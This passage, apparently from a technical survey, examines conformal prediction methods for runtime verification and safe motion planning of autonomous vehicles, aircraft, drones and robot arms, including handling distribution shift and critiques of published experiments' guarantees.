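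The car had to follow a long 180-degree left turn in the CARLA simulator, with random noise on its controls. One controller had learned to imitate a driver. The other used a control barrier function, also learned from demonstrations, which defines a safe set of states for the controller to stay in. CARLA data were again scarce, and the 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs for each controller were too few for the indirect monitor.

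| Controller and requirement | Runs in which the direct bound held | Runs that passed but violated |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, never beyond 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, never beyond 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, return to lane | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, return to lane | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The measured coverage of 92% is within ordinary variation. With 200 calibration runs, the bound's true coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and testing on only 100 runs adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about two points.

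With a single score for the whole trajectory, the indirect monitor needs far fewer calibration runs. In a later F-16 example, Lindemann and Deshmukh used such a score to monitor 70 future steps with 700 calibration runs, where splitting δ would have required 1,399. The indirect bound still held far more often than the required 95% and was looser than the direct one. The aircraft had to stay above 100 feet and, whenever it was below 300 feet, fly no faster than 650 feet per second. Robustness for this requirement compares a margin in feet with a margin in feet per second, so changing the units of one margin can change which runs the direct monitor passes.

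In all these tests, the monitor checked each run once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that repeats the check throughout a run has more chances to be wrong, and δ limits the error probability of each check separately. To limit the error probability over the whole run, the engineer would have to split δ among the checks or use one score for all of them.

### What a pass means

Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem for the direct monitor that if ρ̂ > C, the run satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that the chance of a run both passing the monitor and violating the requirement is at most δ. This holds because ρ̂ − ρ exceeds C in at most a share δ of all runs, and any run that passes and then violates the requirement must be one of these. The proof doesn't show that at most a share δ of passed runs fail, though an operator would naturally read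 the theorem that way. A footnote in the paper does specify that the probabilities are unconditional.

The failure rate among runs that pass the monitor can be as high as δ divided by the share of runs that pass, so it can be much higher than δ when few runs pass. With δ = 0.05, up to 50 of 1,000 runs may pass and then fail. That could be half of the passed runs if the monitor passes 100, but at most 5.6% if it passes 900.

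In their footnotes on checking single components, Lindemann and Deshmukh more carefully state that "if the check passes, the requirement holds" is true with probability at least 1 − δ, where the statement also counts as true whenever the check doesn't pass. In their theorem for the direct monitor, they claim only the bound on robustness, but in the accompanying text they still call a positive bound sufficient for satisfaction with probability 1 − δ.

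The F-16 result needs the same care because Lindemann and colleagues count a test run as a success if it satisfies the requirement or the monitor doesn't pass it. A monitor that never passed any run would also score 100 out of 100. They plot the predicted and true robustness of the test runs but don't state how many passed.

The guarantee can also be uninformative when the system rarely fails. If the system violates its requirement in only 5% of runs, a monitor that passes every run meets the bound at δ = 0.05 while missing every failure. The direct monitor isn't designed to behave this way, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out. For a fairly reliable system, the guarantee is useful as a warning only if δ is well below the system's failure rate.

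### Limiting missed failures

A monitor can instead limit the share of failures it misses. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this by calibrating only on cases that turned out unsafe. Their monitor issues a warning unless the new case's predicted safety score is higher than nearly all of the scores predicted for those unsafe cases. If the new case is unsafe, the usual rank argument bounds the chance that the monitor fails to warn.

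About 20 unsafe cases are enough in principle for a 5% limit, but Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 to keep false alarms down. A system that fails in 2% of runs needs about 1,500 runs to produce 30 failures. But the calibration uses only unsafe cases, so engineers can deliberately collect extra ones, as long as they resemble the unsafe cases met in deployment.

On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, the monitor had 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. It kept missed warnings within the theoretical limit and raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases. Predicting failed grasps by a robot gripper was harder. With missed failures limited to 5%, the monitor missed 5% and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. At a 10% limit, false alarms fell to 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the predicted score with random noise, the limit on missed failures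 still held, but the monitor raised false alarms on at least 90% of successful grasps.

Limiting missed failures is a stronger guarantee than the direct monitor's. If 50 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, a 5% limit allows two or three of them to pass on average, while the direct monitor's theorem would allow all 50. But this guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate among passed runs, which depends on how common failures are. If 900 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, 45 of them could pass. If 11 of the 100 safe runs raised false alarms, the other 89 would pass, and about a third of all passed runs would be failures.

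An assessor can measure that rate by keeping the monitor unchanged and counting violations among new runs that it passes. If 59 independent passed runs contain no violation, the assessor has 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If the monitor passes one run in ten, collecting 59 passed runs would take about 590 new runs.

### Planning for a temporal requirement

An engineer can also build the requirement into the planner. In a 2026 *Automatica* paper, Xinyi Yu and colleagues did this for a robot among agents it doesn't control. As Lindemann and Deshmukh describe it, the planner has a yes-or-no variable for each simple condition at each time, and may set it to "yes" only if the condition holds everywhere in the conformal region around the agents' predicted positions. Further constraints encode "and", "or" and "until", and the planner searches for controls that minimize its objective function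 while making the whole requirement "yes". Such a plan satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, again assuming that the agents don't react to the robot.

In the survey's version of these constraints, a yes-or-no variable can be "no" only if its condition fails everywhere in the region. A plan that leaves any condition undecided is therefore infeasible, even when the requirement could be met without that condition. Maximising robustness instead of using yes-or-no variables produces plans with more margin but takes more computation.

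### Joining a conformal bound to a symbolic proof

The methods so far treat the system as a black box or use a model only of the robot's own motion. Often the engineer knows both the dynamics and the controller, and lacks a usable model only for the neural network that interprets camera images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction for the network and exhaustive analysis for the rest of the system.

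They treat the network's output as the true value plus an unknown error, and find a bound that the error stays within throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α, where α plays the role of δ. Reachability analysis then computes, for each step, a set containing every state the system could reach if the error stays within the bound. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

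Loose error bounds are a problem here because the sets grow from step to step. Geng and colleagues observed that perception errors depend more on where the system is than on the time, so they divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound. A region's score is the largest error in a run while the system is in that region. They split α among the regions and choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates.

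Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. They compared their method with Cleaveland and colleagues', which uses a single score with a weight for each time step.

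| Error bounds | Total width of reachable sets over 90 steps | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time, best result | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| By state, 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| By state, 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| By state, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

In these results, each region gets an equal share of α. Dividing α unequally reduced the total width by less than 4% at best. With seven regions, the sets were 21% narrower than with time-based bounds, but verification took five times as long. It took longer because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches that the tool must follow separately.

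This is a lot of work for a single fixed requirement. The calibration data already consist of complete runs under the final controller, so an engineer could score each run by −ρ and get an answer almost immediately. The reachable sets are more useful when the requirement may change, because the engineer can check a new limit on position or speed against the same sets without new data or a new analysis.

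## Keeping the guarantee when deployment differs from the calibration data

Every bound so far assumes that scores in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. Engineers often calibrate in a simulator or on old recordings, so some distribution shift is normal, and the remedy depends on its cause.

| Cause | Assumption that breaks | What an assessor would notice |
|---|---|---|
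| The world differs from the simulator | Calibration and deployment scores have one distribution | Clearly more than a share δ of deployment scores exceed the bound, whichever planner is running |
| Other agents react to the robot | Their motion doesn't depend on the robot's policy | Scores rise after a change of planner, in the same place and traffic |
| The planner selects plans on which the predictor errs | The chosen plan is typical of the plans used in calibration | Errors are larger on chosen plans than on randomly drawn candidates |

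None of these signs appears in the calibration data, so someone has to log the scores and the planner version during deployment. The last cause matters only when the forecast depends on the robot's plan. If pedestrians ignore the robot, their forecast is the same for every plan, so choosing a plan can't favour forecast errors.

### Taking a higher quantile

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the engineer can bound the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions by some number ε. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the STL monitors. The paper's theory allows a family of distances. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.02, an event with a probability of 3% in the simulator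 has a probability of at most 5% in deployment.

Let C be the p-th smallest of K calibration scores. By the usual rank argument, a new score from the calibration distribution is at most C with probability at least p/(K+1). Switching to the deployment distribution lowers this probability by at most ε, so the bound holds in deployment with probability at least p/(K+1) − ε. To make that at least 1 − δ, the engineer takes

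p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉,

which is the quantile at level (1+1/K)(1−δ+ε). This is ordinary conformal prediction with a failure probability of δ − ε.

| ε, with δ = 0.05 | Score taken at K = 1000 | Fewest examples for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951st | 19 |
| 0.02 | 971st | 33 |
| 0.04 | 991st | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | none, the bound is infinite | no number is enough |

Once the total variation distance ε reaches the allowed failure probability δ, the shift alone could cause all the failures that δ allows, and more calibration data doesn't help. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would require a total variation distance below one in a million, which hardly any simulator could achieve.

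### Where ε comes from

Zhao and colleagues state their assumption for whole trajectories. This is sufficient because computing a score from each trajectory can't increase the total variation distance, but it is stronger than the proof requires, since the distributions of scores can be much closer than those of trajectories. In their simplest example, they added independent noise to each step of one simulated F-16 altitude curve, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 for testing. Over 106 steps, the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is at least 0.46, which would make the bound infinite at their δ of 0.2. They estimated a distance of at most 0.142 between the score distributions, which gives a finite bound.

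Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by drawing up to 1000 trajectories from each distribution, computing the scores, fitting a smooth density to each set and integrating the difference. This estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. It also requires hundreds of runs from deployment, and an engineer who has those could calibrate on them directly, without needing ε. Zhao and colleagues say that they estimated ε only to validate the method, and that in practice it can serve as a tuning parameter, as in robust control.

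If the true distance exceeds the assumed ε, the guaranteed coverage falls by the difference. For example, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and a true distance of 0.05, the bound holds in at least 92% of cases instead of 95%. If ε is larger than the true distance, the guarantee still holds, but the bound is wider than necessary.

### Robust monitors in simulation

The robust direct monitor uses the same score as the ordinary one but with the higher quantile. For the indirect monitor, splitting δ over H future steps would require ε < δ/H, so Zhao and colleagues use a single score for the whole trajectory. One version still bounds the predicted states, while another bounds the margin of each simple condition directly, which is usually less conservative.

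Besides the F-16, they tested a simulated Franka robot arm that had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the monitors to drone swarms. Its logic adds conditions on neighbours to STL, such as requiring that a drone can always reach, within a set communication time, some drone flying below 50 metres.

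| Test | Change from calibration to deployment | δ | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | noise up from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.2 | 0.142 |
| Robot arm, direct | box starts 1 cm further along each axis | 0.2 | 0.051 |
| Robot arm, indirect | same | 0.2 | 0.076 |
| One drone among 5 | reference speed down from 6 to 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.172 |
| Swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones | same | 0.2 | 0.140, 0.077, 0.145 |

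In the F-16 test with 2000 calibration runs, the robust direct monitor uses the 1885th score, while the ordinary one uses the 1601st. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust version reached the 80% target. The ordinary direct monitor also fell short for the five-drone swarm. The indirect monitors exceeded the target in every test. On the F-16 they did so even without the correction, because they were already conservative enough to compensate for the shift.

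These shifts are small for a real deployment, yet every estimate of ε is above 0.05, so all of these robust bounds would have been infinite at the 95% level used in most of the earlier experiments.

For the five-drone swarm, Zhao and colleagues also compared three prediction networks at δ = 0.3, which sets a 70% target, using ε = 0.217, the largest of the three estimates. The direct bound held in 78% of 100 test runs with a recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional one, which is within sampling error of the target, and 87% with a transformer. The transformer's predictions were the least accurate, and its lower bounds on robustness gave little information about individual runs.

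The monitors also differ in speed. With five drones, one check took about 0.05 seconds for the direct monitor, 0.09 seconds for the version that bounds each condition, and 3.1 seconds for the version that searches each region for the worst case.

### Generating calibration data for current conditions

An engineer can also try to reduce the shift before correcting for it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the robot can observe a quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, that largely determines how nearby agents behave. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate agent trajectories or scores for any value of that quantity. During a mission, the robot reads the current value, generates a new calibration set and uses MPC to plan around the resulting regions. A single score covers all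 agents, prediction times and steps ahead.

Robust conformal prediction then has to cover only the gap between generated and real behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues measure this gap with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by a small amount and a small share of scores to move anywhere. They add the small amount to the bound and raise the quantile to account for the share. Total variation distance handles small shifts in every score badly. If prediction errors cluster tightly and all grow by a few millimetres, it can be close to 1 even though the danger has barely changed.

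In the ORCA pedestrian simulator, the planner with the robust correction kept the required safety level under several shifts, while the original conformal planner had more violations. The correction was necessary even when the generated data were close to the real data. Generating more samples can't replace it, because more samples don't fix errors in the model that generates them. The approach doesn't protect against changes that the observed quantity doesn't reflect, such as a local custom of crossing on red.

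### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither ε nor a calibration set from the right distribution. It compares each prediction with what happens and adjusts the bound as it goes. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, built it into an MPC planner. At each step, the planner takes its radius from recent errors, using a working failure probability δₜ in place of δ, and then updates it:

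δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate.

With δ = γ = 0.05, a miss changes δₜ by 0.05 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.0475, and a covered step raises it by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. One miss therefore takes 19 covered steps to undo, which is the ratio of covered steps to misses at 95% coverage. If δₜ starts at 0.05, one miss lowers it to 0.0025, and a second miss on the next step takes it below zero. In theory the radius is then infinite, but Dixit and colleagues cap it at the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits allow.

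If the planner finds a plan every time, the average probability of safety over T steps is at least 1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ), whatever the obstacles do. Here δ₀ is the starting value. With the numbers above, the last term is 2/T, which is negligible over 10,000 steps but lowers the guarantee to 85% over 20 steps. The theorem covers only one-step-ahead errors, which is enough for a planner that replans at every step. The error in a six-step-ahead forecast can be measured only six steps later, so the planner sets its longer-range radii from out-of-date errors.

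A long-run average error rate doesn't bound the risk of a single mission. Suppose a drone flies 20-step missions and has exactly one miss in each. Its error rate is 5%, as required, but every mission contains a miss. The original conformal planner would limit such missions to at most 5% of the total. The misses may also occur when they are most dangerous, since a drone that spends 95% of its time in empty air can meet the target even if its predictions are wrong whenever something flies towards it.

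Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1000 runs for each setting. They compared their planner with one that estimates uncertainty by resampling past errors and one that uses a Kalman filter and assumes Gaussian errors. These are the results for δ = 0.025:

| | Adaptive | Resampling | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the planner stayed feasible | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
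| Collisions avoided in those runs | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance to the frisbee | 2.91 | 14.2 | 5.27 |

The adaptive planner gave the frisbee much less room, which Dixit and colleagues present as its advantage. But it failed to find a plan in about one run in six, compared with one in 34 for the Kalman filter, and the theorem doesn't cover those runs. They attribute the failures to sudden jumps in the radius when the learning rate is too high, and suggest a backup controller. On this task the Kalman filter looks like the better choice.

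### When other agents react to the robot

Suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a cautious car and computes a small radius from their movements. With that radius, the car drives closer to people, who now step aside in ways the recordings don't contain. The engineer can compute a new radius from new recordings, but the resulting policy changes the pedestrians' behaviour again, so the data used to certify each policy don't represent how people behave once it is deployed.

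Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this circularity by bounding the effect of each policy change before making it:

1. Start with a radius r large enough that the resulting plan is known to be safe.
2. Carry out the plan many times and record how far the agents stray from their predicted paths.
3. Compute a calibration-conditional bound q from these scores, using Hoeffding's inequality.
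4. Choose a new radius r′ of at least q plus S times the largest change in any control between the old plan and the new one. S limits how far the agents' paths can move per unit of change in the robot's controls.
5. Plan with r′ and return to step 2.

Step 4 is circular because the new plan depends on r′. The planner can search for a suitable r′ by trial, or use a limit L on how much the plan changes per unit of radius. With κ = S × L, the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. When q is below r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In one experiment, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 metres and q was about 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, whereas ordinary recalibration would have set it to about 1.31 metres.

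S is hard to determine. The formula for it grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, which lowers the confidence of the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that S exists, but there is no useful S for a pedestrian who either crosses or waits depending on a tiny change in the car's speed. Confidence also falls over repeated updates. If each update has a 5% chance of relying on an unlucky calibration set, the guaranteed probability that all of them are sound falls to zero after 20 updates.

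In their first experiment, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, and they deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. Each episode had 1000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%. When they recalibrated with the extra margin, the radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius stabilised. Calibrating only once, at the start, gave a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero.

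In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. A control barrier function filtered its learned policy, changing each action only as much as safety required. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and the reward for progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68. These results are little evidence of safety, because none of the methods compared had a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

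The theory also covers this experiment only in part. It guarantees that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3, but κ was 0.6 here. The radius may have converged anyway because it kept shrinking, and the proof needs only κ below 1 for steps that shrink the radius. More seriously, the planner used the largest of five separate 90% bounds. Each could fail in 10% of runs, so at least one could fail in up to 50%, though the measured coverage stayed above 90%.

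### When the planner exploits the predictor's errors

A valid bound can fail when a planner searches over many candidate plans, even if deployment conditions match the calibration data. Suppose a network predicts the outcomes of 100 plans, and each prediction error independently has a 5% chance of exceeding its bound. The chance that at least one does is 99.4%. The planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, and a plan can look best because the network is wrong about it. The bound may therefore fail for the chosen plan far more than 5% of the time. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) has this limitation because its coverage guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all candidate plans.

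Splitting δ among the 100 candidates restores the guarantee but requires at least 1999 calibration examples. Calibrating on a single score, the largest error over all candidates in a given situation, requires only 19. But computing that score means finding out how all 100 plans would have turned out from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street.

Calibrating only on the plans that the planner chooses takes less work. But if the planner uses the bound to choose, a new bound changes which plans it chooses, and the circularity described in the previous section returns. A system can avoid this by choosing the plan first and using the bound only to veto it. The chance that a plan both passes the veto and violates its bound is then at most δ.

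### Choosing a method

An engineer who can collect runs in deployment with the final planner should recalibrate on them. For δ = 0.05 and 99% confidence, 90 runs are enough for a finite bound, far fewer than Zhao and colleagues used to estimate ε. Because the runs include the agents' reactions and the planner's choices, recalibrating addresses all three causes of the mismatch, as long as the new bound doesn't change the planner's behaviour.

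The iterative method suits a shift caused by other agents reacting to the robot, provided that someone can defend a limit on how strongly they react. Robust conformal prediction suits a shift known, for instance from earlier deployments of similar robots, to be well below δ. When conditions vary widely but depend on something the robot can measure, generated calibration data may bring the remaining shift well below δ.

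If nothing is known about the shift, only the adaptive method still has a guarantee, and it needs a backup manoeuvre when no plan exists. The guarantee is enough for a robot when an occasional miss does little harm, but not when a single miss could kill someone.
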